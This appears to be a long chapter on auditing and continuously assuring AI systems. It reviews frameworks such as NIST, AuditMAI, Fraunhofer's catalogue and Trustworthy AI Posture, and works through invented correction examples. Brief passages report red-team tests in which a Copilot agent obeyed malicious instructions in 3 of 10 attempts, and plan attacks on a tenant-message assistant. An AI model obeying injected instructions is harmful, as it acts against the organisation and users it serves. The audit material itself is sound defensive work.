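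NIST asks organisations to document their test sets and metrics, test under conditions similar to deployment, monitor the system in production, and check whether the tests are effective. People who did not develop the system should take part in regular assessments. However, its framework has no pass marks or testing interval, so an organisation has to set both before an auditor can use the framework as audit criteria.

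NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is still the current version as of December 2026. The framework carries a notice that the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them would affect at least the category that asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity when they manage AI risks. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. It has also outlined a separate draft standard on TEVV, which it will submit to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector.

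A presidential order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but left legal definitions alone for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, accordingly uses "SI" in its framework for examiners, which covers performance monitoring, testing and internal audit. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated the day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Auditors who cite the NIST framework should record the version, since its text and title may soon change.

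### AuditMAI and the collection of evidence

Continuous assurance needs a steady supply of evidence, but many systems do not record what an auditor wants to know. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts that answer concrete questions. Its design has four steps, each supported by a software service.

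| Step | What the auditor does | Supporting service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Describes the system, sets a goal such as fairness, and chooses audit questions | Suggests questions, risks and test cases, drawing on earlier incidents |
| Setup | Decides which parts of the system must record what | Lists the artefacts needed and the tools that can collect them |
| Collection | Gathers artefacts while the system runs, by hand only where necessary | Stores the artefacts and combines different formats |
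| Analysis and reporting | Answers the questions and identifies improvements | Provides dashboards, ready-made queries and reports |

The design came from two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key facts from environmental permits. The auditors were the agency's own legal analysts and its system operators, who had no expertise in machine learning. They wanted to know whether each run had succeeded and how the model's average confidence changed over time for each type of fact. The system therefore had to log version numbers, completion states, confidence values and users' corrections. In the other, small companies pooled health data on a shared platform, and auditors asked whether the software had checked patients' consent before it released data for a study.

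The consent question suits this approach very well, because it can be answered from a log for every study. The confidence question is weaker, since a model can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. Users' corrections are probably better evidence of accuracy, although they include only the mistakes users notice.

Waltersdorfer and colleagues warn against logging everything, partly to protect privacy, and prefer to use the audit questions to decide what to log. This also saves storage, but an auditor who later thinks of a new question may find that the data needed to answer it was never recorded. AuditMAI provides evidence but does not specify which answers are acceptable or who must act on a bad one, so those decisions need a separate procedure.

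### Establishing and then maintaining assurance

A procedure for making that decision comes from the US Department of Defense and two research organisations. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, as long as it operates within its defined scope. Its process has three phases.

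In the first phase, preparation, the developers describe the need, the system and its scope, and divide the general claim of assurance into smaller claims about matters such as safety and performance. They also write an assurance plan that covers what evidence each claim needs, who will review that evidence and how they will keep it up to date after launch.

The second phase establishes assurance through repeated assessment and improvement:

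1. Plan an assessment, which may be a test, survey, inspection, simulation or audit.
2. Carry it out.
3. Analyse the results for gaps and risks.
4. Choose and make improvements.
5. Check that the improvements are in place and that they worked.
6. Have the appropriate people review the argument and its evidence.
7. Obtain their acceptance, or go round again.

Early rounds might expose hazards in a prototype, and later rounds test the system in realistic conditions. The fifth step is a separate test of corrections, which SCARPI lacks.

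The third phase maintains assurance for as long as the system is in use. The operators monitor performance and signs of drift, collect complaints and news of changes in the law, investigate incidents, and control which version runs where. They reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever they discover an unforeseen risk. Retraining counts as a modification that someone has to request and review. Kapusta and colleagues make the original acceptance conditional on this work, so a system is no longer assured if its operators stop monitoring it.

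They also want a single argument to cover safety, security, ethics and performance, because separate reviews can miss faults that none of them is designed to find. In their example, security testers look for ordinary software weaknesses in a robot and a safety board approves its mechanical parts. Neither considers that a misleading pattern placed in front of the robot's camera could make it move dangerously.

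The framework sets no limits for performance or risk and does not assign roles, so two military programmes could follow it and demand very different evidence. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more detail before people can apply it, and they report no trial. The framework's main contribution is to treat maintenance as part of assurance from the start, with a written plan that an auditor can check.

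### Trustworthy AI Posture

Lupo and colleagues go further and turn the NIST cycle into a calculation that software can repeat for every agent. They package the claim, tests, weights and thresholds in an "AI assurance object". In programming, an object is a reusable unit of data and procedures, so a company could create a new copy whenever it starts an agent. The procedure has three stages:

1. Scope. Managers state a claim that they will answer for. Auditors divide it into objectives for particular parts of the system, list the risks to each objective, and link each risk to one or more tests. They also set weights and minimum success rates.
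2. Test, evaluate and verify. Each test produces records of success or failure. The software works out the success rate, combines the rates according to their weights, and compares the result with the minimum. It repeats this at each level until it reaches the claim.
3. Validate. Managers compare the final score with the organisation's accepted range, and the claim gets a green, amber or red status.

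Because the requirements are separate from the calculation, a company could replace Australian guidelines with European ones without rewriting the software. It could also combine the results for individual claims to assess one system, and then all of the company's systems.

The main example is a fictional Australian firm with 2,000 employees that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and a custom agent. Its board claims that both tools protect data and resist attacks.

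| Branch | Tests, with weight and score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data (weight 0.60) | Files labelled by sensitivity (0.35; 0.78), rules against data loss (0.35; 0.85), logging (0.20; 0.95), control of outside AI apps (0.10; 0.90) | 0.85, above the minimum of 0.80 |
| User interaction (weight 0.40) | Simulated attacks (0.50; 0.70), protection during use (0.30; 0.80), access control (0.20; 0.90) | 0.77, below the minimum of 0.80 |

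The overall score is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77, or about 0.818. This is above the board's threshold of 0.80, so the claim is rated "Green with Exceptions", and the failed branch triggers compulsory repairs.

This is a generous result for an agent that obeyed malicious instructions in 3 out of 10 attempts. If all four data tests had scored 1, the claim would have stayed green even with 8 successful attacks out of 10. The sample is also so small that a fourth successful attack would have lowered the actual score to 0.798, and the firm would have lost its green status.

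Lupo and colleagues recognise that weighted scores can mask local failures, so they have the software check each branch separately and keep a visible record of every exception. That helps a manager who reads the exceptions, but a director who sees one green light for each of 200 systems may not read them. The paper also describes the calculation inconsistently. In the example, each branch passes its score upwards, but elsewhere it passes on only success or failure. The second method would give the firm 0.60, well below the threshold. A company would have to choose between the two calculations before using the method, and would be wise to specify failures that always turn the claim red, as Raza and colleagues do for unsafe actions.

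### How thirteen frameworks scored

To show that existing frameworks cannot support continuous assurance, Lupo and colleagues searched academic databases and found 20,973 records. They removed duplicates, screened the rest and read 124 articles in full, which left 13 frameworks. They scored each one from 0 to 5 in three areas: governance (claims, risks and thresholds), operations (how evidence is collected) and audit (how evidence leads to a verdict).

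Level 0 means the framework does not define the process. At level 1, the process relies on static documents, and at level 2, it has a clear structure but people still do the work by hand. Level 3 requires formats that software can read, and level 4 requires continuous evidence and automatic evaluation. At level 5, organisations can share results and software agents can carry out the audit. A framework earned credit only for providing a template, format or procedure, so advice to "maintain a risk register" did not count.

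| Framework | Governance | Operations | Audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| capAI | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GAFAI, a general audit framework | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| SMACTR | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ITAF, ISACA's audit framework, 4th edition | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Z-Inspection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Algorithm Assurance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ALTAI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
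| Ethics-Based Auditing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| TAII, a guide to implementing trustworthy AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid-DLT, which logs evidence on a blockchain | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| SAO, a format for accountability records | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Trustworthy AI Posture | 4 | 4 | 4 |

None of the thirteen reached level 4 in all three areas. The audit procedures have clear stages but depend on documents and manual work. NIST's framework and ALTAI organise risks and principles without a method for reaching an audit verdict. The two technical proposals collect evidence automatically but have no thresholds to judge it by.

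The scores measure how ready a framework is for automation, though, and are weak evidence of how good its audits are. Z-Inspection gets 1 in every area, yet its experts in Copenhagen asked why dispatchers gained nothing from a more accurate model. The comparison also omits ISO/IEC 42001 and AuditMAI, although AuditMAI directly addresses continuous auditing. The edition of ITAF it uses has since been replaced by ISACA.

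The framework's perfect scores, all fours, deserve particular caution because Lupo and colleagues designed the scale and then scored their own framework on it. They list this as a possible source of bias. Their safeguards are strict scoring rules, with no repeat scoring by anyone else. They also gave the framework a 4 for a written specification, while leaving a working reference implementation to future research.

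### Keeping an assurance case current

An assurance case, the structured argument that links claims to evidence, can go out of date one piece at a time. An organisation can keep it current by recording which model version, prompt, tools and data each piece of evidence depends on. When one of these changes, staff look up everything that depended on it. The affected claims may still be true, but they have no support until someone repeats the tests or finds other evidence.

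Suppose the association plans to install the supplier's new model and the booking tool together. Its staff review the assurance case before the launch.

| Claim | Existing evidence | Effect of the update | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant misfiles at most 2 in 100 urgent messages from each language group | A test of the old model | The evidence no longer applies | Repeat the test with the old messages and some recent ones |
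| A tenant's message cannot make the assistant do anything but sort it | Simulated attacks on the old model | The evidence no longer applies, and the claim is out of date because the assistant can now make bookings | Rewrite the claim, then attack the model and the booking tool together |
| Dispatchers can overrule the assistant | Observation of dispatchers at work | The evidence covers sorting but not bookings | Watch dispatchers cancel some test bookings |
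| Software removes telephone numbers before messages reach the supplier | A test of the filter | The evidence still applies, because the filter and its input are the same | Wait for the next scheduled check |

In the repeated test, the new model misfiles 11 of 1,000 urgent messages from first-language writers and 38 of 1,000 from second-language writers. The first claim therefore fails for second-language writers, at 3.8 per cent. A release program can block the new version automatically, but a person still has to decide what to do next.

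Kapusta and colleagues leave each organisation to name that person in its assurance plan. Here the developers run the tests, a colleague from another team reviews the evidence, and the manager accountable for misfiled messages decides. She could keep the old model, stop using the assistant, or accept the new model for a narrower scope, with dispatchers reading all second-language messages themselves. The last option would need a new claim that the software can identify those messages. She keeps the old model and leaves the booking tool off until the attack tests are complete. Under the AI Act, this kind of change to a high-risk system could also require a new conformity assessment.

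The association can use the old model only while the supplier still offers it. It should therefore ask in its contract for notice of new versions, and run a small fixed set of messages through the assistant every day to detect changes the supplier doesn't announce.

### Objections and replies

Automated checks cover only what someone can measure and has thought to measure. A log can record that a dispatcher opened an alert, but not that the dispatcher felt unable to disagree with it. Rao and colleagues found that people's interactions with AI systems came up more often in their workshops than in the literature, which suggests researchers have neglected the subject. Participants also complained that it is often unclear what to monitor.

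Proponents of software-based assurance still rely on human judgement. Waltersdorfer and colleagues expect human interpretation to remain crucial, and Lupo and colleagues leave the thresholds and the final decision to managers. NIST asks organisations to document the risks that they cannot or will not measure. These approaches are good in principle, but people can easily forget a list of unmeasured risks when they also have a dashboard that changes every hour. An organisation could display those risks on the dashboard, each with the date when a person last examined it.

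Constant monitoring can also miss a slow decline. If the association compares each monthly version only with the previous one, and allows the miss rate to rise by 0.2 percentage points each time, the rate could go from 1.0 to 3.4 per cent in a year without failing a check. A fixed limit of 2 per cent would stop the sixth version, but even fixed limits can miss a trend. In a smaller example from Lupo and colleagues, a daily check for drift has a success rate of 0.90 over 20 days, which means two failures. That is below the minimum of 0.95 for the risk but just enough for a green claim, and the score is the same whether the failures were scattered or came on the last two days.

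Lupo and colleagues reply that repeated runs produce a series of results and that exceptions remain visible. But the series helps only if someone tests it for a trend, which their calculation does not do. The regular reassessments that Kapusta and colleagues require offer better protection, provided the assessors compare the system with the version managers originally accepted.

The lack of practical trials is a harder objection to answer. AuditMAI has a partial prototype and two projects behind it, but its designers left a full evaluation for later. Lupo and colleagues tested their method on an invented firm using one company's products. Practice elsewhere is not much more advanced. Rao and colleagues found few validated methods, no agreement on how often to monitor, and worries about cost, privacy and a shortage of qualified staff. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November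 bulletin, still lists monitoring and evidence collection as future work.

In reply, Lupo and colleagues point to the success of posture management in cybersecurity, and note that people can carry out their method by hand before automating it. The precedent is encouraging for checks that have clear right answers. Most of the seven tests in the Copilot example are of this kind, because they concern security settings, such as whether logging is on or whether users need a second form of identification. Checks of fairness and human oversight rarely have such clear answers. For now, a sensible organisation would automate the clear-cut checks and have its auditors spend the time saved on the rest.

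## Turning audit requirements and findings into corrections

An automated check can block a faulty release within minutes, but the fault remains until someone finds its cause, changes the system and tests it again. This work is easier when developers know the audit requirements before they start building. Several teams have therefore tried to turn auditors' checklists into tasks for developers. Most have drawn on the AI Assessment Catalogue from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany.

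### The Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a catalogue for developers as well as auditors. It is mainly a guide to examining a product, though it also covers the processes that keep the product trustworthy after launch. Its 19 risk areas are grouped into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Every dimension except autonomy and control has a risk area for changes in the system or its surroundings.

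An assessment has six steps:

1. Profile. The assessor describes what the system does, where people will use it, and where it ends and the surrounding system begins.
2. Protection requirements. For each dimension, the assessor rates the damage that a failure could do as low, medium or high. A low rating ends the work on that dimension. Reliability can never be low, because if errors did no damage, random outputs would serve just as well.
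3. Risk analysis. The assessor works out which risks matter in each risk area and how much risk would be acceptable.
4. Criteria. The assessor chooses metrics, sets a target interval for each and justifies both choices. Where no metric fits, a qualitative criterion will do.
5. Measures. The developers show what they have done about the data, the model, the surrounding software and daily operation. Depending on the measure, the evidence is a document, a test report or a description of a process.
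6. Argument. The assessor compares the evidence with the targets, first for each risk area, then for each dimension and finally for the whole system.

The housing association's model for ranking applicants for flats affects access to housing, so its fairness rating would be high. One risk is that the model gives a low rank to people entitled to priority. One of the catalogue's 19 definitions of fairness suits this risk well. It requires the false-negative rate (here, the share of entitled applicants whom the model misses) to be the same for every group. The association could aim for a gap between groups of less than 5 percentage points, but it would have to explain why it chose that definition and why 5 points was strict enough.

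Like ISO/IEC 42001, the catalogue leaves its users to set the thresholds. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of machine translation, which developers score from 0 to 100 by comparing its output with a human translation. A German standardisation roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters.

In the final verdict, the assessor must not call the system trustworthy if an unacceptable risk remains in any dimension rated medium or high. If the remaining risks are all negligible, the system passes. Between these extremes, it can pass only if the remaining risks are practically unavoidable because reducing them would make another dimension worse. For example, a lender might accept slightly less accurate credit decisions in return for a model that its experts can interpret. A risk does not count as unavoidable merely because correcting it would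 be expensive. Someone in the organisation must also have the authority to accept the remaining risks and answer for them. The rule's weak point is that the assessor has to interpret the word "negligible".

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) describes the catalogue as the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI that the paper's authors know of, but also cumbersome for practitioners. The catalogue is organised by dimension, so a developer looking for every measure that concerns data has to search all six dimensions.

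### From 242 requirements to 82 tasks

*Towards Trustworthy AI Engineering* (Helmer, Martens and colleagues, 2024) adapts the catalogue for a company that builds software for German health insurers. The company has more than 1,500 employees and annual sales of about €350 million. Its machine-learning projects go through seven maturity levels: ideation, data evaluation, proof of concept, prototype, minimum viable product, pilot and production. Quality gates separate the levels. At each gate, the team, managers and customers can stop a project that is not meeting expectations.

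The researchers and experienced employees went through the catalogue's 242 requirements and found none that they could ignore. They rewrote the requirements as tasks for developers, assigned each task to a maturity level, and merged similar tasks within the same level. This left 82 tasks, which cover about three requirements each.

They then turned the tasks into decisions. For instance, an instruction to analyse the training data for bias became a question about whether bias could be a problem and what the team would do about it. The team answers in a decision record, which also lists the people involved, the arguments for and against, the methods used, and the related requirements and artefacts. An auditor can later use the record to trace a design choice back to the requirements behind it.

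The company tried the records in two projects that had just begun. In one, the team realised while planning that its software would reach the third of four levels of autonomy and leave people with limited control. The team discussed the dangers, and its decisions influenced the proposed architecture, so the correction came before anything had been built.

This evidence is limited. Neither project had reached the later levels or been audited, and Helmer and colleagues do not report how much time the records took. Two of the researchers had also helped write the catalogue.

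The process also has a weakness. It requires teams to consider a question and document their decision, but does not prescribe a result. A team could write that bias was unlikely, give a poor reason and proceed. For the most serious risks, a quality gate should also require a measurement. For example, the housing association could keep its flat-ranking model out of the pilot until the gap in false-negative rates meets its target.

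### A certification scheme in Jira

In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a scheme that relies more on tests. They developed it with CertX, a Swiss certification company, after analysing 38 laws, standards and guidelines, including Fraunhofer's. The scheme consists of objectives and means of compliance, which are the processes, documents and technical methods an applicant uses to meet those objectives.

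| Area | Objectives | Means of compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

Reliability has about three means of compliance for each objective, while human oversight has about one. Forster and colleagues say they began with reliability and transparency because these are easier to automate, and that oversight lacks established methods and metrics. They have left fairness and data privacy for later, so auditors could not yet use the scheme to examine the gap in the flat-ranking model.

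The team put the scheme into Jira, a project management program that tracks each piece of work as an "issue". Each objective is a parent issue, and its means of compliance are child issues. For example, the objective of defining performance metrics has child issues for choosing metrics for each main task, stating the expected performance, and justifying the choice. Each issue also shows its life cycle stage, its risk level, its sources and whether anyone has approved it. The certifier copies the project for each new customer. Missing evidence then becomes an open task in a program that many developers already use.

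A separate software pipeline runs the technical tests. When someone changes the model's code or the dataset, the pipeline retrains the model, evaluates it and stores the results with that version. Developers can use it to monitor their own compliance, and certifiers can use it to test a client's model. The team identified 95 technical methods and selected 50 for trials.

Forster and colleagues tested the workflow on two systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They consider it effective but give no figures for faults found, corrections made or time saved. They also do not say whether a failed test reopens the matching Jira issue. Any company that adopts the workflow should ensure that it does, because otherwise a requirement could remain marked as complete after a new version had failed the test.

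### Correcting an emotion recognition system

The most detailed account of a correction concerns RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the emotions that software detects in a viewer's face. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) first applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to it. Nobody maintained the software any more, so the assessors worked mainly from public code, articles and videos, and had to assume which version of the model the installation used. They were able to list the faults but could not correct them.

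*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes how researchers rebuilt a model so that they could change it. They assessed it for reliability and fairness, made corrections and assessed it again.

The original model chose the right emotion out of four about 54 per cent of the time, much better than guessing. But its average confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent it would have if it considered all four emotions equally likely. The earlier documentation reported accuracy alone, so the researchers found this problem only when they tested the model. The image collections also had no information on age, gender or race, so the researchers could not test for fairness.

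The researchers added a third image collection and labelled the images by age group, gender and race. They altered copies of the images to imitate poor lighting, head coverings and blur. They also built a larger network, with over 300,000 adjustable values instead of about 1,700.

| Measure | Original model | Corrected model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (target: at least 60%) | 53.9% | 68.2% |
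| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy gap between men and women | Not measurable | 3.6 points |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not measurable | 7.9 points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not measurable | 45.6% |

Accuracy probably improved, but the two figures come from different sets of images, so they do not show exactly by how much. Confidence may have risen too far. If the confidence figure covers all predictions, the model is now about 10 points more confident than it is accurate, and the catalogue lists unrealistic estimates of certainty as a separate risk.

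The most troubling result is that the model was right less than half the time for people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68 per cent for younger people. The researchers left this gap uncorrected because they could not find more images of older people, who are not the installation's main audience. They still concluded that the gaps were acceptable in every category and that the system satisfied both dimensions. They had set a numerical target for accuracy but stated none for the gaps between groups.

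Under the catalogue's final rule, a shortage of images does not count as a conflict between dimensions, so the system could pass only if the assessor considered the risk to older viewers negligible. That judgement is defensible for an art installation, where a mistake only changes the plot of a film, but it would not be for a robot that monitors older people's faces for signs of pain. The researchers acknowledge that other uses would require a correction first. They also lacked time to assess other dimensions with a medium rating, so the trial could not reach a verdict on the whole system.

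A later proposal, which shares two authors with the emotion recognition trial, would make it clearer which findings a team can leave uncorrected. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones in a design for a job-matching platform. If a hard constraint is broken, for example because a chatbot has recorded a candidate's skills wrongly, the process stops until someone corrects the problem. If a soft constraint is broken, the violation is logged and influences later decisions. Soft findings include, for example, recurring differences in how the software extracts skills from different groups. Such differences can do harm if they persist, so each soft finding should have a review date and a limit at which it becomes hard.

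### Fixes that improve one dimension and harm another

A correction can make a system fairer but less accurate. The Fraunhofer catalogue requires a written justification for such trade-offs. Fikardos, Lepenioti and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness Optimisation Process*, offer a way to compare the possible corrections before choosing one. Their process has four stages:

1. Identify. Engineers, lawyers, managers and users describe the system on documentation cards. Separate cards list possible fixes and their known drawbacks.
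2. Assess. The team measures the system and rates its risks.
3. Explore. It tries fixes, alone or in combination, in a test environment. It discards those that break a requirement and ranks the rest, using weights that reflect what the organisation cares about most.
4. Enhance. A person chooses a fix. The team applies it, updates the cards and monitors the system, and starts again if a new problem appears.

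Fikardos and colleagues demonstrated the process on an imaginary bank that predicts whether a client earns more than $50,000 a year. They used 1994 US census data and tested for bias by sex. The table shows three of their six measures. Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy for high earners and for low earners, had to be above 0.7. The prediction gap is the share of women for whom the model predicts a high income, minus the share of men. The detection gap is the same difference, calculated only for people who actually have high incomes. Both gaps had to be between −0.1 and 0.1.

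| Fix | Balanced accuracy | Prediction gap | Detection gap | Within all three limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.744 | −0.358 | −0.377 | No |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.726 | −0.038 | 0.064 | Yes |
| Optimised pre-processing | 0.715 | −0.096 | −0.008 | Yes |
| Rejection option classification | 0.714 | −0.040 | 0.041 | Yes |
| Reweighting | 0.713 | −0.071 | 0.029 | Yes |
| Prejudice remover | 0.668 | −0.218 | −0.473 | No |
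| Adversarial debiasing | 0.664 | −0.210 | −0.460 | No |
| Calibrated equalised odds | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Gerry-Fair | 0.470 | 0 | 0 | No |

Four fixes removed most of the bias but lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. Two others, adversarial debiasing and the prejudice remover, widened the detection gap, though they might have been expected to narrow it. The last two fixes in the table eliminated both gaps, apparently because the model no longer predicted a high income for anyone. A fairness target therefore needs a minimum accuracy as well, because a model can treat men and women equally and still be useless.

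The team then ranked the four acceptable fixes together with the original system. With equal weights for all six measures, the disparate impact remover ranked first. It alters the input data so that they reveal less about a person's sex. When accuracy received 80 per cent of the weight, the original system ranked first, so the recommendation was to keep it.

That result came from a mistake in how the team applied the method. The original system had exceeded the limits on both gaps, so the team should have excluded it along with the failed fixes. The disparate impact remover would then have won even with the heavy weight on accuracy, because it was the most accurate remaining option. Weights are suitable for choosing between acceptable systems but should never make an unacceptable one acceptable, especially where the limit comes from a law such as the AI Act. As with thresholds, managers should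 agree on the weights before they see the results.

While designing the process, Fikardos and colleagues consulted 22 experts and representatives of a port, a media company and a hospital. They acknowledge that their demonstration used hypothetical systems, considered only fairness and left out a full risk assessment. They also accept that ranking the options does not resolve the trade-offs.

### A correction cycle in numbers

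An invented audit of the flat-ranking model shows how a finding leads to a correction, and how easily a team can misread the results. In the "plan" step, the housing association sets the criterion that the gap in false-negative rates between online applicants (group A) and paper applicants (group B) must be below 5 percentage points. In the "do" step, it uses the model for a year.

For the "check" step, caseworkers read old files without seeing the model's rankings and identify applicants who were entitled to priority. They find 1,000 in group A, of whom the model missed 100, or 10 per cent. In group B they find 200, of whom the model missed 32, or 16 per cent. The gap is 6 points, which looks like a breach. But group B's sample is small, so the auditor calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval:

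gap ± 1.96 × √( a(1 − a)/m + b(1 − b)/n )

Here a and b are the false-negative rates of the two groups, and m and n are the numbers of entitled applicants in the samples. The first check gives:

0.06 ± 1.96 × √( 0.10 × 0.90/1,000 + 0.16 × 0.84/200 ) = 0.06 ± 0.054

The true gap is plausibly between about 0.6 and 11.4 points. The whole interval is above zero, which is fairly good evidence that the model serves paper applicants worse. But the interval includes values both above and below 5 points, so the auditor has proved neither a breach nor compliance.

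The association should have decided in the "plan" step what to do about an inconclusive result. If it acts only on a proven breach, small groups get very little protection, because with these two rates the auditor would need about 8,600 entitled applicants in each group to prove that a 6-point gap was over the limit. It is fairer to make the association prove compliance, because only the association can collect more data.

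The association therefore begins the "act" step without waiting for proof. As a temporary measure, caseworkers read every paper application themselves. The developers look for the cause and find that the scanning software often loses handwritten notes about medical needs, and that the training data contained few paper forms. As a corrective action, they replace the scanning software, add more paper forms to the training data and retrain the model. The managers also change the plan for future checks to require at least 2,000 entitled applicants from each group.

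The second check uses files that the developers kept out of the training data. The retrained model misses 200 of 2,000 applicants in group A, or 10 per cent, and 240 of 2,000 in group B, or 12 per cent. The gap is now 2 points:

0.02 ± 1.96 × √( 0.10 × 0.90/2,000 + 0.12 × 0.88/2,000 ) = 0.02 ± 0.019

The interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 points, entirely below 5, so the model meets the criterion, although group B probably still fares slightly worse. The larger samples and the smaller gap both helped. With these rates, about 840 entitled applicants in each group would have been just enough to show compliance.

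Meeting the criterion does not guarantee that anyone is better off. If group A's false-negative rate had risen to 14 per cent while group B's stayed at 16, the gap would also have been 2 points. The association should therefore limit each group's rate as well as the gap. It should also count false alarms, because a model could avoid all false negatives by giving everyone priority.

The two checks also do not prove that the correction worked. Group B's rate fell from 16 to 12 per cent, but the first figure came from only 200 people. By the same formula, the interval for the 4-point improvement runs from about −1.3 to 9.3 points, so the original model might have been just as good. Before the caseworkers stop reading the paper applications, the developers should run the original model, with the original scanning software, on the same 4,000 files. If it also misses about 12 per cent of group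 B, the retraining achieved little, and the developers still need to find out why paper applicants fare worse.

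## Whether a sound process shows a trustworthy system

After two checks of its flat-ranking model, the housing association had clear criteria, good records and a corrective action, but still did not know whether retraining had helped paper applicants. An auditor could approve the procedure and still be unsure about the model. AI auditors are often in this position, because most of the evidence they collect is about process. In Buscemi and colleagues' scheme for the AI Act, for example, controls far outnumber tests. Audit designers disagree about how much such evidence shows about the system.

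### The arguments for and against process evidence

Supporters of process audits begin their argument with the limits of testing. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) points out that a neural network can receive too many different inputs for anyone to test them all. Suppose 1 in 1,000 repair messages describes a danger the housing association has never considered, such as a refrigerant leak from a new type of heat pump. A random test of 1,000 messages has about a 37 per cent chance of including no such message, and staff who did see one might mislabel it as routine.

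A good process can limit the harm from a failure that did not appear in testing. If tenants can easily complain, someone reads the complaints, and a manager has the power to switch the model off, the association may learn of the fault from the first tenant and correct it before it affects many more. The process will also apply to later versions of the model.

The main argument on the other side is that a well-run organisation can do harm efficiently. Suppose the association used its rent-arrears model to decide which tenants to take to court, with the objective of filing cases sooner. It could document its data, train its staff, test the model's accuracy and meet its objective while evicting people who would have paid a week later, and better management would let it evict more of them. Records are also usually easier to improve than models, so an organisation that wants a good audit result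 may work mainly on its records.

Both sides have a point, because they defend different claims. A good procedure is evidence that an organisation will notice and correct faults, while a test is evidence of how one version behaves. How often good procedures and good results go together is an empirical question that researchers have studied for decades in other industries.

### Selection and effect

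Certified organisations can do better than others because certification may improve them, or because organisations that were already better may be more likely to seek it. Researchers call the second reason a selection effect.

Suppose that models from certified suppliers miss 2.0 per cent of urgent messages and models from other suppliers miss 3.6 per cent, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Before any supplier was certified, the two groups' models missed 3.0 and 4.0 per cent, so the gap was already 1.0 point. The estimated effect of certification is the remaining 0.6 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without certification both groups would have improved by the same amount.

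A buyer who only wants a good model can benefit from the whole 1.6 points, whatever causes them. A regulator deciding whether to make certification compulsory should care only about the 0.6 points, because forcing a poor supplier to get certified does not make it like the suppliers that would have volunteered.

### Evidence from older management standards

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, the best-known study of ISO 9001's effects on workers, Levine and Toffel (2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. They estimated each firm's probability of adopting the standard from its characteristics, and compared adopters with similar firms that had not adopted it. Only about 0.6 per cent of firms adopted the standard in an average year, according to the study's online appendix.

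The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster at adopters than at the other firms. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot remove differences that the data do not record, such as unusually capable managers. The outcomes also do not include product quality, which ISO 9001 is supposed to ensure.

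Estimates of how ISO 9000 certification affects profits depend heavily on the comparison group. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* followed publicly traded manufacturers from 1987 to 1997 and found that their finances improved after certification, relative to similar uncertified firms. The size and timing of the improvement varied with the firms chosen for comparison. Quality Magazine describes a study that reached the opposite conclusion, because registered companies did better than others by the same margin before and after they registered.

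Research on OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, bears more directly on trustworthiness because it measures the harm the standard is meant to prevent. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries. Certified workplaces had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones even before certification. Using matching and difference-in-differences, the researchers estimated that certification then reduced cases by a further 20 per cent. This is good evidence that safer workplaces are more likely to become certified and that certification makes them safer still.

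A Spanish study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), points to the opposite conclusion, based on a survey of 5,147 firms.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms | Statistically significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 | No |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 | No |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 | Yes |

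The last row does not show that certification causes deaths. The table compares firms from very different industries at a single point in time, and Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that certification was more common in dangerous industries, perhaps because firms there are under more pressure to look safe. The data may also contain errors. About 37 per cent of the firms were classed as certified, which seems high for a sample in which more than half had fewer than 50 employees. The American study has a stronger design, but the Spanish one shows that selection can work in either direction, so a buyer can't assume that certified firms were better to begin with.

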